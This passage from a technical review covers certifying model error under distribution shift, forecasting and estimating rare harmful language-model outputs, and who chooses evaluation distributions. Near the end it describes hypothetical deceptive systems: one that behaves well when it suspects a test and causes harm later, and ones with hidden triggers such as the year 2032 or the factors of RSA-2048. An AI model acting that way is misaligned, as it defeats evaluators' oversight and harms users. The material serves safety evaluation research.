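Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the uncertainty set, which includes too many distributions, so they add assumptions about the structure of the shift. In the picture example, suppose that only the shares of day, night and snow can change. Within a total variation distance of 0.30, the worst mixture moves thirty percentage points from day to snow, and the misclassification probability reaches 9.5%, compared with 30.6% without this restriction. If the limit is instead that no share can grow more than tenfold, the worst mixture is 90% night and 10% snow, which gives 4.8% rather than 5.7%. Both results rely on the familiar assumption that the pictures within each region stay the same.

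### When every picture changes a little

A carmaker fits a new camera that makes every picture slightly brighter. No new picture exactly matches an old one, so $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common. Total variation and Hellinger distance are both 1, the other two measures are infinite, and all four bounds on the error rate are 100%, although the pictures look the same to a person. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, give this as their reason for preferring Wasserstein distance.

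Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the inputs are. Imagine $P$ as a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into $Q$. The distance is the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(X,X')\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two inputs, and $\pi$ is any way of pairing inputs $X$ from $P$ with inputs $X'$ from $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01 if every picture moves by 0.01, or if one picture in a hundred moves by 1 and the others don't move.

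If a loss $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then moving the inputs by $\varepsilon$ on average can raise the average loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. The right-or-wrong loss has no such $L$, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two labels. If every input lay just on the correct side of the boundary, a tiny shift could make the classifier mislabel all of them.

The bound therefore needs a margin between the inputs the classifier gets right and the nearest ones it gets wrong. Let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest misclassified input with the same correct label. Suppose the classifier already gets 1% of pictures wrong, $D = 0.1$ for another 4%, and $D = 0.5$ for the other 95%. How much can the error rate rise if the pictures move by an average of 0.01?

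In the worst case, the pictures closest to the boundary move first. Pushing the 4% over the boundary uses 0.004 of the budget. The remaining 0.006 is enough to push another 1.2% of all pictures a distance of 0.5, which raises the misclassification probability to 6.2%. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit this description to Ho-Nguyen and Wright and note that it has the form of a knapsack problem, which involves packing the items with the best ratio of value to weight.

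A smooth substitute gives the same answer. Replace the jump with a ramp that falls from 1 at an error to 0 at distance $m$:

$$g(x) = \max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{D(x)}{m}\right), \qquad R_Q \le \mathbb{E}_P[g(X)]+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

The ramp is never below the right-or-wrong loss, and its slope is at most $1/m$, so the error rate after the shift is at most the ramp's average under $P$ plus $\varepsilon/m$. With $m = 0.5$, the bound is 4.2% plus 2%, which is again 6.2%. With $m = 0.1$, it is 11%.

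Le and colleagues point out that the bound is easy to calculate once the distances $D(x)$ are known, but that computing them exactly can be hard when the classifier is a neural network. A lower limit on $D(x)$ is enough for a valid bound, and a verifier can provide one by proving that a region around $x$ contains no errors. An attack program that finds a nearby error gives only an upper limit on $D(x)$, which is not enough to bound $R_Q$.

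Unlike the bounds that reweight inputs, this bound can differ between two classifiers with the same error rate, because the classifier with larger margins has the lower curve.

### Adding noise on purpose

Kumar and colleagues avoid the search for margins by changing the classifier. Before classifying a picture, their program adds random noise to it. Two similar pictures then produce nearly the same mixture of noisy copies, so the chance of an error changes smoothly from one to the other. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ changes the accuracy by at most

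$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. A shift of a tenth of $\sigma$ costs at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of a full $\sigma$ costs at most 38. More noise therefore gives a flatter curve, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify in the first place.

The noise can also change many pixels together. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues measure distance by how much the red, green and blue channels are turned up or down. A strong tint changes thousands of pixel values but is a small distance on this scale. On CIFAR-10, a version of their method that randomly keeps one colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% however large the colour shift. Calculating a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

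The guarantee applies only to the noisy classifier, and only to kinds of change for which someone has defined a distance in advance. Kumar and colleagues leave weather patterns, a harder case, to future work, so the guarantee does not yet cover changes such as snow.

### Newer certificates

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, combine Wasserstein distance with neural network verification. Their bound is

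$$R_Q \le R_P + \varepsilon\,L_\ell L_f$$

where $R$ stands for average loss, $L_f$ limits how fast the network's output changes with its input, and $L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss changes with the output. The inequality itself is standard, as they acknowledge. Their addition is to take $L_f$ from a verifier, so that an analyst can check every term except the radius. For deep networks, though, such constants become very large. With $L_\ell L_f = 100$, an average movement of 0.005 already adds 50 percentage points.

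As stated, the bound is also wrong. A program that labels every picture "cyclist" is a counterexample. Its output never changes, so $L_f$ is zero, and the formula implies that no change in the inputs can raise its average loss. But the loss rises if $Q$ contains more pedestrians than $P$. The error in the proof is to assume that the two inputs it compares have the same correct label. The bound does hold if every input keeps its label as it moves, as with noise or a change in brightness. Kumar and Le and their colleagues build this condition into their definition of distance by making the distance between inputs with different labels infinite. Their bounds are therefore uninformative under label shift, since even a small change in the class shares makes the distance between the distributions infinite.

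*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) drops the requirement that the loss have a limited slope. For each distance $t$, it finds the largest increase in loss that moving any data point by at most $t$ can cause. It then takes the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that lies above these values. The average loss can rise by at most the curve's height at $\varepsilon$.

This works even for right-or-wrong loss. In the example with margins of 0.1 and 0.5, no move shorter than 0.1 causes a new error, but a longer one can. The lowest concave curve is a straight line that reaches 1 at distance 0.1. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this line adds ten percentage points, so the bound is 11%, the same as with the ramp of width 0.1. The method also gives a lower limit of 3.3% on the worst case, which is exactly 6.2%.

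The upper limit depends on the correctly labelled picture closest to the boundary. In a large test set, that picture will probably be so close that the bound is useless. Chu's method looks more valuable for losses that change continuously but so steeply that a bound based on the largest slope would be infinite.

Le and colleagues show that a classifier with a lower worst-case cross-entropy, a smooth training loss, can have a higher worst-case error rate. With two labels, cross-entropy is about 0.69 whether a network barely prefers the correct label or barely prefers the wrong one. A network that is barely right on every picture therefore has a higher average loss than one that is barely wrong on 99% and confidently right on 1%. They prove that such reversals can occur in the Wasserstein worst case at every positive radius. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose order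 by estimated worst-case error was the reverse of their order by estimated worst-case cross-entropy. Only the right-or-wrong loss, possibly rescaled or with a constant added for each label, always ranks classifiers correctly. The ramp still gives a valid upper limit for each classifier, but comparing two classifiers by their ramp values can mislead.

### Where does the radius come from?

The main objection to all these bounds is that nobody knows the radius before deployment, and recent work has not removed this problem. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares methods that output a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. Every method in the comparison that allows for a shift needs the size of the shift as an input.

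The bound quickly becomes too high to use as the radius grows, so choosing a generous radius is not a safe default. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the trade-off for systems trained against a Wasserstein worst case. One term in its error bound shrinks as the radius grows and vanishes once the set of distributions within that radius includes the real one, while another term, the error added by guarding against more distributions, keeps growing. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), which certifies causal estimates carried over to a new environment, reports a benchmark on which its general certificate was uninformative for most of the radii tested. The radius there also had to come from knowledge of the subject rather than from the fit to the data.

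Some researchers do learn a radius from data, but usually a small one around the sample, to allow for the difference between the sample and $P$. Hu and colleagues point out that such a radius shrinks as the sample grows, whereas theirs stays fixed because it represents a real change between training and use.

A radius smaller than the true distance can still give a correct bound, as *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves for decisions based on a sample. In the picture example, the new mixture has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.348 from the old one, but a radius of 0.038 gives a bound of 3.66%, which is the true error rate. Most of the divergence came from changes that did little to raise the error rate. An analyst can't rely on a smaller radius in advance, because whether it is large enough depends on where the errors lie.

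One reply to the objection is to stop choosing a radius and ask how far the distribution must move before performance becomes unacceptable. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) calls this smallest harmful shift the stability of a system and measures it by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a threshold $y$,

$$I_y(P) = \inf\{D(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}]\ge y\}$$

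The argument for this approach is that people find it easier to say what loss they couldn't tolerate than to specify the size of a shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) links the approach to sensitivity analysis in statistics, where researchers ask how much the data would have to change to overturn a result. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) define a similar measure that covers both corrupted inputs and changes in subgroup proportions, and use it to compare models and the features they rely on.

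Stability is the smallest divergence at which the bound on the error rate reaches a given level, so it can be read from the curve of bound against radius. For the picture classifier, a shift with a divergence of 0.065 can raise the misclassification probability from 0.57% to 5%. That is less than a fifth of the divergence of the 60/30/10% mixture, which raises the probability to only 3.66%. Stability therefore describes the worst a shift of a given size could do, and is a poor guide to what such a shift will usually do.

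The curve shows how quickly a guarantee weakens as the distribution moves. But with right-or-wrong loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result by Hu and colleagues also applies here, so the curve contains no information about the classifier beyond its ordinary error rate. When the loss can take many values, such as a repair cost, the curve also reflects how bad the worst cases are. A Wasserstein curve is informative even for right-or-wrong loss, since it depends on the margins.

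Most engineers would probably find a threshold on something they can observe more useful than a divergence of 0.065, which is hard to interpret. If snow pictures replace day pictures and nothing else changes, the misclassification probability reaches 2% when snow makes up 5.8% of the pictures. A carmaker can compare that share with how often it snows in a city such as Oslo.

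## Why are bounds on rare errors the most fragile?

A shift that adds a few tenths of a percentage point to a 1% error rate can multiply an error rate of one in a million by several hundred. The table shows the Hellinger and total variation bounds from the previous section for four error rates.

| $R_P$ | Bound at Hellinger distance 0.01 | Multiple | Bound at total variation 0.001 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
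| 1% | 1.30% | 1.3 | 1.10% | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.058% | 5.8 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.0001% | 0.023% | 229 | 0.1001% | 1,001 |
| 0 | 0.020% | | 0.10% | |

Even a classifier that makes no errors under $P$ could err on 0.02% or 0.1% of inputs after the shift, because the shift may bring in inputs that $P$ never produces and that the classifier gets wrong. This part of the bound depends only on the distance. When $R_P$ is one in a million, it makes up nearly all of the bound, so reducing $R_P$ to one in a billion would hardly lower the bound.

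If the density ratio is at most 2, an error rate of one in a million can at most double. But to justify that cap, an engineer has to know how common the rarest inputs are, and data on those inputs are scarce.

### Shifts that ordinary data don't reveal

Suppose an operator checks 3,000 logged inputs and finds none of a certain kind. By the rule of three, that kind could still make up 0.1% of use. If it does, and the classifier always gets it wrong, the error rate is at least 0.1%, a thousand times a bound of one in a million. To rule out a share above one in a million, the operator would have to check about three million logged inputs and know what to look for.

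Comparing whole distributions is no easier. Even if an analyst knows $P$ exactly and has 1,000 inputs from a distribution $Q$ at a Hellinger distance of 0.01 from it, any statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate will miss the change at least half the time. In the worst case for that distance, the error rate under $Q$ is 0.023%, and about 80% of samples of 1,000 inputs contain no misclassified ones. If the error rate under $P$ were 1%, missing this shift would be tolerable, because it would add at most 0.3 percentage points.

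### A rare component at almost no distance

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove a related result about the worst inputs in a large deployment. They give each input a risk score, which is higher when the system is closer to failing on that input. For a deployment of $N$ inputs, they consider the score that one input in $N$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest score the deployment will produce.

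The construction starts with a test distribution $P$ whose scores are exponentially distributed, so the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$. On average, one input in $N$ then scores above $\ln N$, which is about 13.8 when $N$ is a million.

In the deployment distribution $Q$, high-risk inputs replace a share $2/N$ of the original inputs. The scores of the high-risk inputs follow the original curve, moved up by $c = \ln N + D$, where $D$ can be any positive number. These scores all lie above $c$, so at least two deployment inputs in $N$ score above $c$. The one-in-$N$ score therefore rises by at least $D$.

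The distance between the distributions stays small because so few inputs changed. In the picture of Wasserstein distance as moving sand, only a share $2/N$ of the sand has to travel, and it travels a distance $c$:

$$W(P,Q) \le \frac{2(\ln N + D)}{N}$$

For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the density ratio is just under 1 below $c$ and at most $1+2e^D$ above it. Less than $3/N$ of $Q$ lies above $c$, so

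$$D(Q\,\|\,P) \le \frac{3}{N}\ln(1+2e^D)$$

With a million inputs and $D = 10$, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.00005 and the divergence at most 0.00003. Both upper bounds go to zero as the number of inputs $N$ grows, for any $D$.

In the same example, a system that fails whenever the score exceeds 20 has a failure probability of one in 485 million under $P$ and about two in a million under $Q$, nearly a thousand times higher. Testing on $Q$ would rarely expose the problem. A sample of 1,000 inputs from $Q$ has a 99.8% chance of containing none of the high-risk kind, but a deployment on a million inputs has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

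Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a sufficiently cautious forecast could still be high enough. An analyst can also allow for the shift by planning for a deployment $\rho$ times as large, if high scores are at most $\rho$ times as frequent in deployment as in testing. This limit only has to hold in the tail, but in the example with $D = 10$, $\rho$ would have to be about 44,000.

### A line through the near misses

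Schwarzer and Niekum studied a forecasting method from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A developer may test a language model on a thousand prompts and then receive billions in use, so the worst prompts will probably not be in the test set. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the hundredth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. Some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others, so even a test without failures gives information.

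The method converts each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and ranks the prompts by it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

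Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two-thirds of its value. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in rarity, which gives a forecast of about 1.7% for the worst prompt in 100,000.

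To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making it. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to compute. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If the forecast's average error and its rate of landing within a factor of ten describe the same set of forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

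In all these tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to later work. They hope that past prompts will often represent future ones, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

### Where the forecast was too low

Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, even without a shift, fitting the line to ten scores makes it slightly too steep on average. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger still. This bias may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

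A rare kind of prompt can easily outweigh that safety margin. If it makes up a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs, the chance that it is absent from $M$ test prompts but present among $N$ deployment prompts is

$$(1-\epsilon)^M\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]$$

This is about 82% for $\epsilon = 0.32\%$, $M = 44$ and $N = 891$, the sizes in one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments. The line then describes only the common prompts. If the scores of common prompts carry little information about the rare prompts, a better formula for the line won't help.

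Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on 85,601 prompts from real chatbot users that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where the forecast was furthest below the truth for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

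These figures come from test sets of only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of each set, too large a share to count as a tail. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined, including the toxicity of the prompt and the length of the reply. They think that some of these scores have an upper limit, which the real values approach but the line exceeds. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the tail can't tell in advance whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

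### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum keep the straight line and change the model to fit it. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure the gap between its predictions and the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that gap. The model could also close the gap by becoming riskier on the test prompts, so the main version of the method applies only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

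The main experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with instructions never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts were moderately good attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold, shrinking a typical error from 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts and correcting the forecasts afterwards with a fitted formula each reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

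The new training had a smaller advantage in a simulated maze with rare traps. It reduced the squared error 14-fold, while simply training the agent to score well reduced it 15-fold. With a fitted correction added to each, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

On the toxic prompts, the first attempt damaged the models so badly that most of their replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes a typical error about 1.8 times smaller. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally.

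Training can also allow for a shift the developer expects. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast more than quadrupled. Training on splits of the same kind reduced that error 59-fold. This required samples from the deployment distribution, and a developer who has those can also test on them directly. The training would help later, when the developer needs new forecasts from small test sets. None of the experiments tested a trained model on a kind of shift that was missing from its training.

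### Estimating a rare output directly

An analyst who can write down the input distribution exactly can estimate a tiny probability without linear extrapolation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several methods for doing this. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton work, has also proposed ways to choose the distribution.

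Their models take a text and return the single most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so each model is a classifier with about 48,000 labels. The inputs that produce a given target token serve as the error set $E$.

Wu and Hilton specified eight input distributions, one of them consisting of hexadecimal characters, and used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce the most likely of these tokens 0.7 times on average, and the rarest almost never.

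Importance sampling gets round this by drawing inputs from another distribution, with density $g$, that makes the target more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each success:

$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,1_E(x)\right]$$

Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and $g$ makes each of the relevant inputs 100,000 times likelier. A tenth of the draws from $g$ then produce the output, and each of these counts as 1/100,000. A thousand draws give an estimate with a standard error of about 10%, while plain sampling would need roughly 100 million draws for the same precision. The weak point is the search for $g$, because if it misses the inputs that cause the output, the estimate is zero or much too low and nothing in the sample reveals the error.

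The other approach, activation extrapolation, works with the numbers inside the network just before it outputs a token. In one version, the analyst records these numbers for $n$ inputs and splits each record into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. The analyst then pairs every such part with every remainder to make $n^2$ artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is often untrue.

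Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Before comparing the methods, though, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely stages, just as a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low.

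The better method therefore depends on the penalty for each kind of error. With a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method usually did best. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, which seems the better choice for a safety case, extrapolation did better because of its upward bias. Even the "true" values are uncertain at this level. A probability of one in a billion is based on about four successes in 4.3 billion runs, so its standard error is nearly half its size.

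### A correct estimate for the wrong inputs

Suppose a method found that a random hexadecimal string produces a certain token with a probability of exactly one in a billion. This would still be an $R_P$. A user who pastes a string that triggers the token gets it every time, and the probability for random strings doesn't limit how often users do that. It also doesn't cover English sentences, which that distribution never produces. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds for arbitrary prompts in use.

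The input distribution can also change over time. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimated failure probability close to zero could be accurate for today's inputs but would no longer apply once 2032 began.

One advantage of importance sampling is that an analyst who keeps the inputs that caused failures can recalculate the sum for a new distribution $Q$ without running the model again, by replacing $p(x)$ with the density $q(x)$. This is reliable only if the original search covered the inputs that matter under $Q$. The analyst also needs a formula for $q(x)$, which nobody can write for the prompts that the public sends to a chatbot.

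### Chance in the prompt and chance in the reply

Most deployed language models do use randomness. Let $r(x)$ be the elicitation probability of a harmful reply to prompt $x$. The overall probability is

$$R_P = \int r(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

For a deterministic classifier, $r(x)$ is 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the weight of the error set. With randomness, a failure can be rare because the prompt is rare, or because a common prompt leads to harm only once in many thousands of replies. Sampling more replies to a fixed list of prompts improves the estimates of $r(x)$ for those prompts but provides no information about $p(x)$.

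*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured $r(x)$ for 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Both tests used the same requests, so the whole increase came from randomness in the replies.

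Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, this time on the replies. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, collected replies from the altered model, and weighted each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The results matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies drawn by plain sampling would include an average of 0.05 harmful ones. Another language model judged which replies were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

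They then had a chatbot rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The model Phi-4 responded harmfully to this wording with an estimated probability of about one in a million. For the worst of the 25 rephrasings, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%.

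An evaluator who tested only the original wording could estimate its one-in-a-million probability of a harmful reply very precisely. But if one person in 10,000 used the other wording, the average probability would be about one in 50,000, roughly 20 times higher.

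## Who chooses the distribution, and what if an attacker does?

Nobody can work out from the model how many people use the more harmful wording, because that depends on the users. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates for single requests to approximate the risk on requests they haven't tested, which requires a distribution of requests. The person who chooses that distribution often works for the company that wants the probability to be low.

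The table lists six places a distribution can come from. (A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a system fail.)

| Source | What a low misclassification probability shows | Who could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged use | Errors are rare on inputs like those in the log, in the same proportions | The operator, who decides what the log includes |
| Expert estimates | Errors are rare if the experts have the frequencies right | Whoever picks and pays the experts |
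| Uniform inputs | Errors make up a small share of all possible inputs | Whoever defines the input format |
| Training data with added noise | Errors are rare close to the training data | The developer, and anyone who can slip data into the training set |
| A red team's process | This team rarely succeeds in a single attempt | Whoever sets the team's budget and instructions |
| A distribution optimised to cause errors | The search found no distribution with frequent errors | Whoever restricts the search |

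### Logs and expert guesses

Sampling from logs of past use usually comes closest to the deployment distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The researchers measured the rate of each kind in these replies and, after the release, in real traffic.

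The comparison was with one of OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consists of real user prompts selected because they had made models misbehave before. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, predictions based on the logged conversations were right about the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

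Predictions from the logs were less accurate for the rates themselves. For the model GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. One misbehaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. But most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about gradual changes in how people use a chatbot, but the researchers warn that it doesn't show robustness to a sudden change in what the model can do.

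The operator still controls the log. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Privacy is a good reason for several of these exclusions, but someone who wants help with a crime is probably more likely than most users to open a temporary chat. If temporary chats made up 5% of use and failed ten times as often as the rest, the true failure rate would be 1.45 times the rate measured from the log.

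Outsiders can't check any of this, because only the developer has the logs. Williams and colleagues tried replacing the logs with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error in the predicted rates grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is good enough for a rough outside check, although people who accept free chatbot access in return for publishing their chats are not a random sample.

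Neither log is long enough to reliably include very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Without logs, experts have to guess the input distribution. They can look up how often it snows in Oslo, but they have much less information about a language model, whose operational profile Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define over all the tasks it could meet in practice. Those researchers' reading tests showed how much the assumed mix of questions can matter. An expert who wanted to please the developer could get a low error rate without inventing anything, by favouring one plausible mix over another.

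### Every possible input

An analyst can avoid guessing frequencies by making every possible input equally likely. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this uniform distribution is certain to include every input that causes a catastrophe, if any exist. But these inputs may be highly unrealistic, and people may be likely to encounter only a small fraction of them.

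Suppose a spam filter reads messages made up of 26 letters and the space, and fails on every message that begins with a certain 20-character phrase. A random string begins with that phrase with probability about $2\times10^{-29}$. If one in 1,000 real messages begins with it, the filter fails on 0.1% of real messages. The density ratio for these messages is about $4\times10^{25}$, so even an extremely low failure rate on random strings does not guarantee a low failure rate on real messages.

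The meaning of "uniform" also depends on which outcomes someone chooses to treat as equally likely. If every combination of pixel values is equally likely, nearly every picture is grey static. Making day, night and snow equally likely gives a very different distribution.

The Alignment Research Center also suggests adding noise to the training data as a compromise, which gives a wider distribution that is more likely to contain a failure. Suppose a classifier takes a single number, its training inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it errs only on inputs between 6 and 7. The error probability is about one in a billion. Adding enough noise to raise the standard deviation to 3 increases the error probability to 1.3%, and a tester will probably find the fault within a few hundred tries. With a standard deviation of 100, the error probability falls to 0.4% because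 most inputs land far outside the faulty range.

None of these figures estimates how often the classifier will err in use, and a developer who is free to choose the noise can determine the figure through that choice. Noise is also extremely unlikely to turn a daytime picture into a snow scene.

### A red team as a distribution

Red-teaming normally produces a list of inputs that caused failures. If the list is empty, the developer knows how many attempts the team made, but not how close it came to causing a failure.

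The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the red team as a random process $D$ that produces inputs. Its example is an AI engineering assistant $M$, which reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. A detector $C$ returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is the team's chance of success in one attempt:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,C(M(x))=1\,]$$

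If that chance is one in 10 million, a team that makes 10,000 attempts will find nothing 99.9% of the time. The team would almost certainly also find nothing in a system where the chance is one in a trillion. An estimate of the probability could distinguish the two systems.

To get such an estimate without seeing a failure, the analyst has to use the system's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure probability is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas seeing a failure would take around $10^{18}$.

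But the three conditions have to be independent under $D$. If the same inputs always satisfy all three, the failure probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Suppose a filter fails on messages that are in Finnish, entirely in capitals and full of chemical formulas. People who write one of these kinds of message may also tend to write the others, and a red team may have different habits. Each frequency measured on the red team's messages could then match real use exactly, while their product was far below the real failure probability.

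In one application the Center has in mind, $D$ doesn't need to match real use. The Center worries about a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and causes harm later. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use. A harmless system would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, so rough estimates of how likely each system is to produce one could be enough to tell the systems apart.

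This works only if $D$ sometimes produces inputs that the system takes for real use, and ordinary tests seem to do this poorly. Williams and colleagues gave records of tests and of real conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked which was which. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It labelled their simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the one for real conversations.

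The 2024 article says that if the inputs change, its estimates "might be highly uninformative" about the probability of catastrophe in practice, and that ordinary red-teaming has the same problem. A red team could make its inputs more realistic, for example by having other AI systems modify the training data. But if a deceptive system misbehaves only on one particular input that the team doesn't know of or can't produce, the estimate will miss the danger.

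### From an optimised distribution to random bits

*Competing with sampling* opens with a setup in which one process adjusts $D$ to make failures as likely as possible, while another adjusts the model to make them as unlikely as possible. If $D$ could be any distribution and the model had even one bad input, the first process would put all of $D$'s weight on that input, and the failure probability would be 1. In practice $D$ must be restricted to some form, and a low failure probability applies only to distributions of that form.

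In the post, that form is meant to be very flexible, so that it includes distributions that nobody can sample from. The example is a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Developers would like to train that behaviour out without first finding the factors.

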